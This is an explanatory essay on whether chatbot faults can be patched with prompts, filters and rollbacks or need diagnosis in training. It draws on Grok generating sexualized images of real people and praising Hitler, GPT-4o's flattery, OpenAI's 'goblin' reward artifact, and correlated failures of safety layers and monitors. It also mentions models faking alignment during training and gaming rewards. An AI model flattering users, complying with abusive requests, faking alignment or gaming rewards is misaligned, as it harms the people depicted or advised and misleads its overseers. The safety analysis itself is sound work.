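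Anthropic both built and tested the filter, so outside measurements would be useful too. Even so, the results show that a filter can stop a very large share of a particular kind of harm with little effect on ordinary users, which supports the claim that patches can add real protection.

But this filter took Anthropic a long time and a large testing budget, unlike a patch that a developer can put together in a day after a bad headline. A developer that already has such a system can extend it more quickly, and Anthropic says it can rapidly adapt the rules to cover new attacks.

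The subject also suits a filter, because a classifier can often recognize instructions for making a nerve agent from the conversation alone. Flattery is harder to recognize, because whether praise for a business plan is flattery depends on how good the plan is. A filter that caught undeserved praise would need to judge the plan better than the chatbot did. The furniture shop's filter has an easier task, since it can compare each promised refund with the order record.

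### Grok's images in January 2026

A filter also works only on the products where the developer installs it. xAI's chatbot Grok, which can edit images, has its own app and website. It also has a public account on the social network X, where anyone could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to change it. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children this way, and Grok posted the results publicly.

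Grok posted far more images after December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It estimates that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images of men, women or children, including more than 23,000 of children.

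The center's estimate has some limits. It relied on an AI tool to classify the pictures, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The center also did not look at what users had asked for, so its total includes images that Grok invented from a description as well as altered photographs of real people. But Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, found a similar scale using a different method. She followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

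AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European nonprofit, says that Grok produced the images in response to simple requests. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August. Because the company had chosen to let Grok make sexual images, the fault was at least partly in its policy and safeguards. It was clear, even without investigating the model's training, that a filter on requests to undress real people would help.

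On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, for all users on X. The first curb came more than a week after the surge began, and the more specific one came after two weeks. OpenAI had needed five days to recognize and withdraw its flattering update. Restricting a feature to subscribers can't have required much engineering, so xAI probably spent most of the delay deciding to act.

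The curbs worked on the public account. AI Forensics found that 53% of the images in its sample from the end of December showed people in minimal attire, compared with less than 10% by January 13 and 14. The payment rule can explain only part of this drop. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If they had carried on as before, the total number of images would have fallen by 78%, but the share showing people in minimal attire might have stayed much the same. AI Forensics concludes that X had put some safeguards in place, perhaps before it announced them.

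If we combine the two changes, the number of such images may have fallen to around 4% of its earlier level. The figure is rough because it assumes that subscribers made as many images as before, and some users would have lost interest anyway. But the reduction is large, and Reuters also noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualized images.

Reuters then tested the Grok chatbot itself. Nine reporters submitted fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those cases the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade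 the person. In a second round on January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%. With so few requests, the drop could be chance, and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had changed anything in between. Even if the improvement was real, Grok still complied with two-thirds of requests two weeks after X announced its measures.

This is largely because xAI had left other ways of reaching Grok open. Conger and colleagues report that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Even on X, the block seemed to follow the announcement's wording rather closely. Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

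AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations with Grok in mid-January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some appeared to show minors, and the organization reported this to the French authorities. The sample shows what people could still get from Grok, but not how many requests it refused.

A single test of Grok could easily have been misleading, because a chatbot's account of its own restrictions is not good evidence that they work. When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on January 20, it declined and said that people could no longer reliably get such images from it. Desmarais reports this answer alongside the findings of AI Forensics in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. A week later, the Reuters reporters were getting such images most of the time.

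Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, objected to the payment rule because it did not meaningfully limit the model itself. He was right about that rule, but the case does not show that only a change to the model would have helped. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a nonprofit that investigates online abuse, notes that ChatGPT filters unsafe image requests before it generates anything, and that abuse of such tools has been far less visible. The three companies may also have trained their models to refuse, and the Reuters test cannot show whether the refusals came from training or from filters. Still, xAI could very probably have stopped most of the harm by applying an ordinary filter early and on all its products.

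### Grok's words in May and July 2025

xAI had already used patches several times for what Grok wrote. In February 2025 users found that its instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and taxes. It also expressed doubt about how many Jews were murdered in the Holocaust. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and prevent employees from changing them without review.

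In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". But xAI blamed an update to a separate piece of code on the night of July 7. It said the update had restored some discarded instructions, which were active for 16 hours before the company took the chatbot offline.

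According to xAI's account, reproduced by Engadget, its engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions and identified three passages as the cause. One said Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread. The company deleted the old code and reorganized the system around it. It also said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

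If this is correct, xAI repaired the fault by experimenting to find the instructions that caused it and then removing them, much as Anthropic did with the word limit in Claude Code.

The three passages may not be the whole explanation, however. Musk said the day after the incident that Grok had been too compliant and "too eager to please", which sounds like a description of the model. Both accounts could be true. The passages might have triggered a tendency to echo other people that the model already had from its training. In that case, xAI removed the trigger but left the tendency. One test would be to give several other models the same passages and threads. If those models did not praise Hitler, the passages could not be the only cause.

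Grok's behavior over the next few days gives some reason to suspect a deeper problem. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI said that it had "tweaked the prompts" in response (Willison, 2025). The new instructions told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (The Decoder, 2025). xAI also noted in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", and this time it did not claim that the model was sound.

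This was a different model, and the immediate cause was a web search, so the July fault had not simply returned. In both cases, however, Grok took its opinions or identity from whatever text it came across. A general tendency to do this would explain both episodes, but the public evidence is not enough to confirm it.

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that one sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how such systems respond. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that xAI's focus on prompts will produce changes of style but not fundamental ones. Both can be true because a sentence can completely change what a chatbot writes without changing what the model has learned, and another sentence or a strange search result can then bring back the old behavior. Full Fact also says that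 no engineer can consider every input when testing a prompt, and recommends filters that check questions and answers as they pass through.

Outsiders could verify little of what xAI said. Anyone could read the prompts it had published since May, but xAI said the July fault came through code that inserted other instructions, so reading the published prompt would probably not have revealed it. The review promised in May might also have missed the July change, even if it worked as intended, because that change took a different route. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), on the website of US Senator John Hickenlooper, asks the company what checks it had introduced after May and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

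Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that published prompts show what a developer intends but are only weak evidence of what a model will do. They would like developers to record each version of a prompt, the reason for each change and the setting in which it runs, and to provide test results showing how reliably the prompt works. For the July incident, that record would have to include the instructions added by other code. An outsider with access to the same model could then run it with and without the three passages to test whether they caused Grok to praise Hitler.

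## When an added layer lowers risk and when it hides a fault

OpenAI and xAI each put more than one patch on the same fault, and the furniture shop could do the same. It could keep the line in the system prompt about checking the delivery record, add an input filter that compares a customer's complaint with the record before the chatbot answers, and add an output filter that compares every promised refund with the record afterwards. According to the case for patches, each adds a layer of protection. How much the shop gains from all three depends on whether they fail in the same conversations.

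This is the defense in depth that OpenAI has adopted as a principle. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Defense in depth*, calls for several independent and redundant layers, so that nobody relies on any one alone. People have not always used the term consistently, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, and the requirement that the layers be independent is easy to forget.

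### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that each of the shop's three layers misses 10% of harmful cases, meaning conversations in which the chatbot would otherwise promise an unearned refund. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three miss the same case is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The prompt and the filters fail independently if the filters are equally likely to fail in a conversation whether or not the prompt failed.

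But all three layers use the same delivery record. Suppose that in 5% of harmful cases the driver entered the wrong date, so that a table that came on time appears in the record as late. These cases defeat every layer at once. Each layer still misses 10% overall, because it also misses another 5% for reasons of its own. That is 5 in every 95 of the remaining cases, and if the layers are independent in those cases, the share that gets past all three is

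0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5.0%

So about fifty times as many harmful cases get through. The shop could not discover this by testing each layer separately, because each would still miss 10%.

| Number of layers | Missed if the layers are independent | Missed if 5% of cases defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

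With the shared cause, the second layer roughly halves the harm and later layers barely reduce it further. The shop would gain more by getting its drivers to enter the right dates. If that cut the shared cases from 5% to 1%, three layers that each missed 10% would together miss about 1.1%.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai describe the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each have a one in ten chance of failing. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still one in ten, which is ten times the risk of relying on a single technique that fails once in a hundred.

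They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. The same is true of patches, so a mediocre one can be worth having. Suppose the shop has one layer that misses 10% of harmful cases and can add one more. A filter that misses only 5%, all of them cases the first layer also misses, would reduce the total missed to 5%. A filter that misses 30%, but independently of the first layer, would reduce it to 3%.

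Aviation engineers depend on this kind of multiplication, and it has sometimes misled them. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that US regulators expect a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. No laboratory can run a test that long, so engineers measure how often a part fails and multiply that rate by the failure rate of its backup. They therefore thought it practically impossible for a Boeing 747 to lose all four engines on one flight. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four over the Indian Ocean because it had flown into volcanic ash, and they restarted only when the plane had sunk below the cloud. Nobody had considered ash, and the industry had taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as a fault in the instruments.

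On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup guidance computer identical to the main one. A number too large for the software shut down both computers within milliseconds of each other, and the rocket broke up.

Downer notes that engineers can avoid assuming independence by testing two parts together. This is slow for aircraft parts, which rarely fail, but a chatbot developer could run 10,000 harmful cases through all its layers fairly quickly. If the shop did this, it would expect about 10 cases to get through if the layers were independent, but the shared cause would let through about 500. But the test would only work if it included some deliveries with the wrong date, and the shop would include those only if somebody had thought of them.

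### A rollback shortens the exposure

The prompt and the filters reduce the rate at which the fault harms people, but a rollback reduces how long the fault lasts, so it doesn't belong in this multiplication. Everyone remains exposed at the full rate until the developer restores the earlier version, and the developer won't start until someone notices the fault. OpenAI took about three days to notice that its flattering update was at fault. A company that took three months to notice would leave its users exposed for three months, even if it rolled back just as quickly.

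A rollback resembles the emergency response measures that the NRC includes in its definition of defense in depth. It can deal with a fault that nobody foresaw or built a filter to catch, as long as a recent update introduced the fault. It is a useful addition to a filter because the two fail in different circumstances.

But a filter can delay the rollback. Suppose the shop's accounts department demands a rollback once it has found 50 bad refunds. At ten a day, this takes five days. With a filter that stops 95% of them, one bad refund gets through every two days, and it takes 100 days to reach 50. By then the shop has lost as much money as it would have without the filter. It would do much better to count the drafts the filter blocks, because that count would reach 50 in a little over five days, after the shop had paid out only two or three bad refunds.

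### What makes chatbot patches fail together

A system prompt works only if the model is disposed to obey it. Suppose the shop's model has learned to agree with whoever is writing to it. When a customer insists that the table was late, the model may ignore the instruction about the delivery record for the same reason it would have promised the refund without that instruction. The prompt then tends to fail in the conversations the shop wrote it for. If the model has instead learned to end conversations quickly, the same instruction might work well, because checking a record takes little time. Without a diagnosis, the shop can't predict whether the instruction will work.

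A filter can have the same weakness if it is also a language model. A small business might well use one model, with separate instructions, to answer customers and to check those answers. If the model treats a customer's claim as true when it drafts an answer, it may do so again when it checks the draft.

Using a different model for the filter helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of many models, including 349 in one dataset, and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common when the models came from the same developer, had the same basic design or were similar in size. It was also more common between more accurate models, so if a developer switches to a more accurate filter model, the mistakes that remain may be more like the chatbot's.

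*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 568 forecasting questions, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect step. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. Neither paper tested safety filters, and forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, since an unexpected event surprises every forecaster. Still, it would be rash to assume that models from different companies fail independently. Long before chatbots, according to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how the same assumption failed for programs that different people had written to do the same job.

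The people who build the layers can also cause them to fail together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines. The same mechanics had serviced all three, and they left the sealing rings off every new oil plug they fitted.

In a chatbot, the equivalent mistake is usually a gap in the policy. A developer decides which outputs count as harmful, then uses that decision to write the prompt, train the filter and choose the tests. The block on Grok's bikini pictures let leotards through. If xAI had written all its protections around the same narrow description of revealing clothing, adding more would not have helped. A filter built from the list of harms in OpenAI's earlier safety tests would have let emotional reliance through, and the tests would not have detected it.

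Layers can also fail together because of the model's disposition to produce a behavior. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that rates measured one layer at a time understated how much got through the full set. Leaving aside a dedicated safety classifier, most of the link between the layers' failures disappeared once the analysis controlled for how readily the unprotected model produced each behavior. If that pattern holds more widely, a repair that weakens the disposition would also make the existing layers more reliable.

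Deliberate attacks make shared weaknesses more important. The 5% of harmful cases that get past all three of the shop's layers are a small share of ordinary conversations. But someone who wants free furniture can keep trying stories until one gets a refund, then use that story every time.

The shop could make at least one layer, its output filter, much more independent by using an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program would look up the delivery date and block any refund the record does not support. It would not read the customer's message, so it would not share the model's tendency to agree with the customer. It would still fail if the delivery date in the record were wrong.

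### Shared failures in training

Dung and Mai argue that training methods share failures too, so a developer may not avoid these problems by training the model better and leaving the patches out. They examine seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend and consider whether each would fail under each of seven conditions.

The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments provide the reward, and a variant in which an AI's judgments do. Another, weak-to-strong generalization, has a less capable supervisor train a more capable model. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI abilities, models that only pretend to share human goals during training, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

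The three techniques just described are easy to add to current training, but Dung and Mai find that they fail under almost all the same conditions. All three use the same basic training process and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, if a model learns to pretend to be honest while its trainers are watching, human and AI judges could both reward the pretense.

Proposals with quite different weaknesses tend to have larger practical drawbacks. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. They are more hopeful about combining two techniques with moderate drawbacks. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might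 expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. It might fail against a pretending model, but it should work under several conditions that would defeat debate. Six of the seven techniques remain vulnerable if the model generalizes from its training in a dangerous way.

These are reasoned judgments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They focus on catastrophes caused by highly capable systems and leave out monitoring and other ways of limiting the harm from a model whose training has partly failed. They don't examine system prompts or filters, so we can't tell from their results whether a filter would fail along with the training. But they consider the approaches they left out promising because those approaches are so different from training.

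This supports combining patches with training instead of relying on retraining alone. If customers' star ratings made the shop's model too agreeable, further training on star ratings would share the original cause of failure, while a program that checks refunds against the delivery record wouldn't depend on those ratings. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly for combining controls on the training data, the model's weights and the deployed system, because each fails in characteristic ways when used alone.

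### Protection outside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a stronger case for putting protections outside the model. It argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on something, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Refusing to state anything false would be similarly limited as a defense against propaganda, because a propagandist could ask the model for an accurate summary of the news and add misleading context afterwards.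 Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers and others should put most defenses against misuse where the attack takes place. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

This is only partly an argument for surface-level patches. An email scanner can examine the link, but a filter on the chatbot has only the same innocent-looking email as the model. A check outside the weights helps mainly when it has information the model lacks, or can use the information more reliably than the model does. The shop's output filter would help if it has the delivery record and the chatbot has only the customer's story.

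Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they say it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. They originally made another exception for sexual images created without the subject's consent, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. A developer can still refuse all requests for such images, whether or not the subject consented, and they consider that trade-off worthwhile. In the Reuters tests of Grok, however, the reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, so a lack of context does not explain why it complied.

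Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule, arguing that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He thinks deciding between them takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

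O'Keefe's position fits the chatbot cases better. When GPT-4o flattered people, most of them were not trying to misuse it, and the model had access to the whole conversation. The argument about missing context also applies poorly to bad medical advice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that studying the model makes sense when the concern is people relying on its flawed medical or legal advice. Their argument is strongest where harmless and harmful requests look alike, and in those cases neither retraining nor an ordinary filter will help much.

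Someone can believe that safety depends on the whole system without favoring added layers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson, who study engineering accidents, say that safety belongs to the system, and that an inspector can't tell whether a plant is safe by examining one valve. Yet they rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They argue that redundancy protects against random failures but not design errors. An extra layer can even cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed in a Michigan reactor as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

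A disposition is more like a design error than a worn-out part, because every copy of the model has it and it can appear whenever a suitable situation arises. So the criticism applies fully to a second copy of the same model used as a checker, but less to a program that works from different information. A chemical engineer can often buy a safer solvent, but a developer may need months to remove a disposition and may not succeed. In the meantime, a protective layer may be the best available option.

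### How a layer can hide a fault

The criticisms so far concern layers that protect less than they seem to. A layer can also make a fault harder to see because it works well. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, identified this problem in nuclear plants, aircraft and other complex technologies. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he says engineers have made many of these systems largely proof against single failures, but that elaborate layers of defense also make a system "opaque to those who control it".

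In a plant with several layers of protection, most mistakes have no visible consequences. Bad decisions about design, maintenance or training can therefore accumulate for years before they combine with an unusual event to cause an accident. Reason cites an industry analysis of 387 root causes behind events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators initiated only about 8% of them, and most of the rest began in maintenance or in decisions by managers.

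Reason also distinguishes types of failure from tokens, which are the particular ways a type appears. Poor training, for example, is a type that can produce many different unsafe acts, most of which nobody could have predicted. He uses "tokenism" for safety efforts that concentrate on preventing particular acts from happening again. At the furniture shop, a refund for a table that came on time is a token, and the tendency to agree with customers is the type. The refund filter removes that token but leaves the type, so the chatbot can still tell a customer that an indoor lamp is safe in the rain.

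Reason still wanted to keep the defenses, however. He thought some unsafe acts would happen whatever managers did, so a system would always need a variety of protections between an act and its consequences. His advice was to work on the types as well. If we apply this to chatbots, he would support the shop's filter as long as the shop also worked on the types.

*Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes an accident in which a backup helped to hide a fault. An Air Force system had a relief valve that an operator could open if the pressure rose too high, and a second valve in case the first failed. When the operator sent the command to open the first valve, the indicator lights came on but the valve stayed shut. The operator thought it had opened and so did not open the second valve, and the system exploded.

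Investigators found that the light's circuit detected only whether power was reaching the valve, not the valve's position. The second valve was useless here because the operator would open it only after learning that the first had failed. According to Marais and Leveson, the backup had made the engineers so confident that they saw no need to examine the wiring. They use the case to show that relying heavily on one safety measure, such as redundancy, can hide faults and so make a system less safe.

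The number of complaints about a chatbot can mislead a developer about the underlying rate of a behavior, meaning how often the model produced it before the prompt and filters suppressed it. Complaints come only from users who saw the behavior and were bothered enough to write in.

Suppose a model gives a certain kind of harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the developer installs a filter that stops 95% of those answers, about the rate Anthropic's first weapons filter achieved in its tests. Users now see the harmful answer in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. A year later the developer releases a new model with an underlying rate of 1 in 200. If the filter still stops 95%, users see the answer in 1 of every 4,000 conversations.

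The new model is five times worse than the old one, but users see the fault only a quarter as often as they did before the filter was added. A manager who remembers the original complaints might reasonably think the patch is still working.

A large developer could notice the change if it kept count. In 500 million conversations, visible harmful answers would rise from 25,000 to 125,000. The shop, with 400 conversations a week, would go from about one every 50 weeks to about one every ten weeks, and nobody there is likely to notice a trend. A large company can miss the change too if it isn't counting that kind of fault. OpenAI, for example, wasn't counting sycophantic answers when it released its April 2025 update.

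The higher underlying rate matters when the filter is less effective or absent. If the new model phrases its harmful answers differently and the filter stops only 80% of them, users will see them in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, the rate that prompted the patch. If the developer puts the model into another product without the filter, as xAI did when its restrictions on X didn't cover the Grok app, users there will see harmful answers in 1 of every 200 conversations.

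### Measuring the underlying rate

Defenders of filters can fairly reply that a filter has to detect a harmful answer before it can block it, so it can also keep a record. Before the shop had a filter, it learned about bad refunds only when the accounts department found them. A log of blocked drafts gives it a dated list of the model's mistakes. In the example above, the shop would see about four blocked drafts in ten weeks with the old model and about 19 with the new one, so the deterioration would be easier to see than without a filter.

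Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company running its own model can monitor queries and look for malicious use afterwards, which is far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can study hundreds of messages from one account, while the model has to assess each request as it comes. But they also said in 2024 that there was little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

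The log is useful only if someone reads it and corrects for the filter's errors. Suppose the filter blocks 600 drafts in 100,000 conversations, and reviewers find that 475 were really harmful. The developer also needs to know what the filter missed. Reading unblocked conversations at random is a slow way to find out, since only about 25 of the remaining 99,400 would contain a harmful answer, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would probably find none. It is quicker to feed the filter harmful answers prepared in advance and see what share it stops. If it stops 95%, then

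underlying rate = 475 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 100,000 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The estimate's accuracy depends on the prepared answers. If they all resemble last year's mistakes, the developer will overestimate how much the filter stops and underestimate how often the new model errs.

Prepared cases also show whether the filter is still working. Downer describes a similar concern about the Boeing 737's rudder controls, which had a primary slide and a backup. In 1995, US regulators warned that the backup could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster. A chatbot filter that rarely blocks anything could also break unnoticed. Its log might be empty because the model has improved or because someone disconnected the filter during an update.

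The other patches do not produce such records on their own. When an input filter blocks a request, its log contains the request but not the answer the model would have given. To see that answer, the developer would have to run the model privately on a sample of blocked requests. A prompt edit leaves even less evidence, because when it works, the model never writes the bad answer. To measure the underlying rate, the developer has to run the model without the added line, much as OpenAI did when it checked for goblins in samples without the Nerdy instructions. After a rollback, the developer can keep the withdrawn version and test it privately.

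These tests cost far less than retraining a model. The shop could run last month's conversations through its chatbot twice, with and without the line about the delivery record, and count the unearned refunds each time. If it repeated this before every model change, it would know whether the chatbot's underlying tendency to grant them was getting stronger.

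## What it takes to diagnose a disposition

The shop can learn how often its chatbot would give money away by counting unearned refunds, but it can't learn from that count whether the chatbot does so because it tends to agree with customers or because it tends to end conversations quickly.

A diagnosis has to explain where the behavior appears and what in training produced it, and predict what the model will do in untested situations. Those predictions are a good way to choose between explanations. For example, the shop can take an afternoon to test the chatbot with the question about the lamp in the rain. A chatbot that agrees with everyone should get it wrong, whereas one that only favors short answers should get it right, because the correct answer is just as short as the wrong one.

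### Six steps

A full diagnosis, with the repair that confirms it, goes roughly like this:

1. Count the behavior.
2. Find where it clusters, for example in certain products, settings or versions.
3. Propose a cause that would explain the clusters.
4. Test the cause against the training data and the rewards.
5. Remove the cause and train again.
6. Check whether the next model still has the behavior, including in situations the developer did not train it on.

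Suppose the shop finds that unearned refunds are more common among customers who sound confident, however long the conversation lasts. That suggests the chatbot tends to agree with customers rather than rush, and training on star ratings is a plausible cause. The shop could compare the ratings for replies that gave in with the ratings for replies that held firm on the same complaints. If the replies that gave in received higher ratings, the shop has a good reason to train the next model without the ratings and see whether the behavior changes.

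A developer can stop partway through a diagnosis. In its published explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI got about as far as the third step, since it pointed to the reward signals without isolating any of them.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI got much further with the goblins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The use of a rare word can nearly triple and the word can still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

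The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where it clustered. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference. The clustering also made it unlikely that the habit came from a general internet fashion, which would have affected all of ChatGPT more evenly.

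OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit, and its comparison of training outputs pointed to the reward for the Nerdy style. That reward gave higher scores to the versions with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. We would expect something closer to half if creatures had no effect on the score.

That did not explain why goblins had multiplied at nearly the same rate in responses without the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. According to OpenAI, developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for further training, so a goblin that earned a reward in one setting can end up in those examples, and the model then learns to use goblins elsewhere. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and also mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate.

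OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. This was close to a surface-level patch, since it removed the setting where the habit was strongest without changing the model. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started too early to benefit from OpenAI's changes to the rewards and training data.

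*ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that OpenAI patched Codex with an instruction telling GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were strictly relevant. OpenAI names the same creatures as verbal tics in its account of the investigation, so the diagnosis probably made the patch broader than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can measure how often the model mentions these creatures when the patch is off.

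The evidence that the reward caused the goblins is good, but OpenAI's account does not include the strongest test, a goblin count for a model trained without the reward. If the goblins persisted in such a model, the reward would be at most part of the explanation.

### What made the goblins easier than most faults

OpenAI could find mentions of goblins by searching for the word, so it could sort millions of responses automatically, with few mistakes, and compare them across personalities, datasets and stages of training. Flattery has no such keyword, so someone has to judge each case.

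Even so, about four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this time its researchers spent on the problem, and most of it may have been waiting, because the first count had not worried anyone. But the delay was long enough for another model to begin training with the fault.

The account is also OpenAI's own, published after users noticed the odd instruction in Codex and asked about it. Outsiders could confirm parts of it. Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, counted creature words in its own traffic and found the same rise. Finding the cause was much harder. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of tests by someone who had no access to the training data. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. The tester concluded that the evidence went against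 a training artifact and leaned toward coding personas as the cause. OpenAI's account then attributed the rise to a training reward.

The tests used short, direct questions, whereas the goblins mostly appeared as metaphors in longer answers. A better test might have found them, but tracing them to the reward required records that only OpenAI had.

OpenAI says the investigation produced auditing tools but does not describe them, so it is hard to say how much they would help with a fault that has no keyword to search for.

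### Counting faults that have no keyword

A developer can use another language model to do the judging. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this before releasing a model. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. A separate automated check looks for kinds of misbehavior not on the list.

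This is much closer to ordinary use than a set of difficult test questions. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests. Williams and colleagues also say that the check for new faults would have caught "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, before GPT-5.1 came out.

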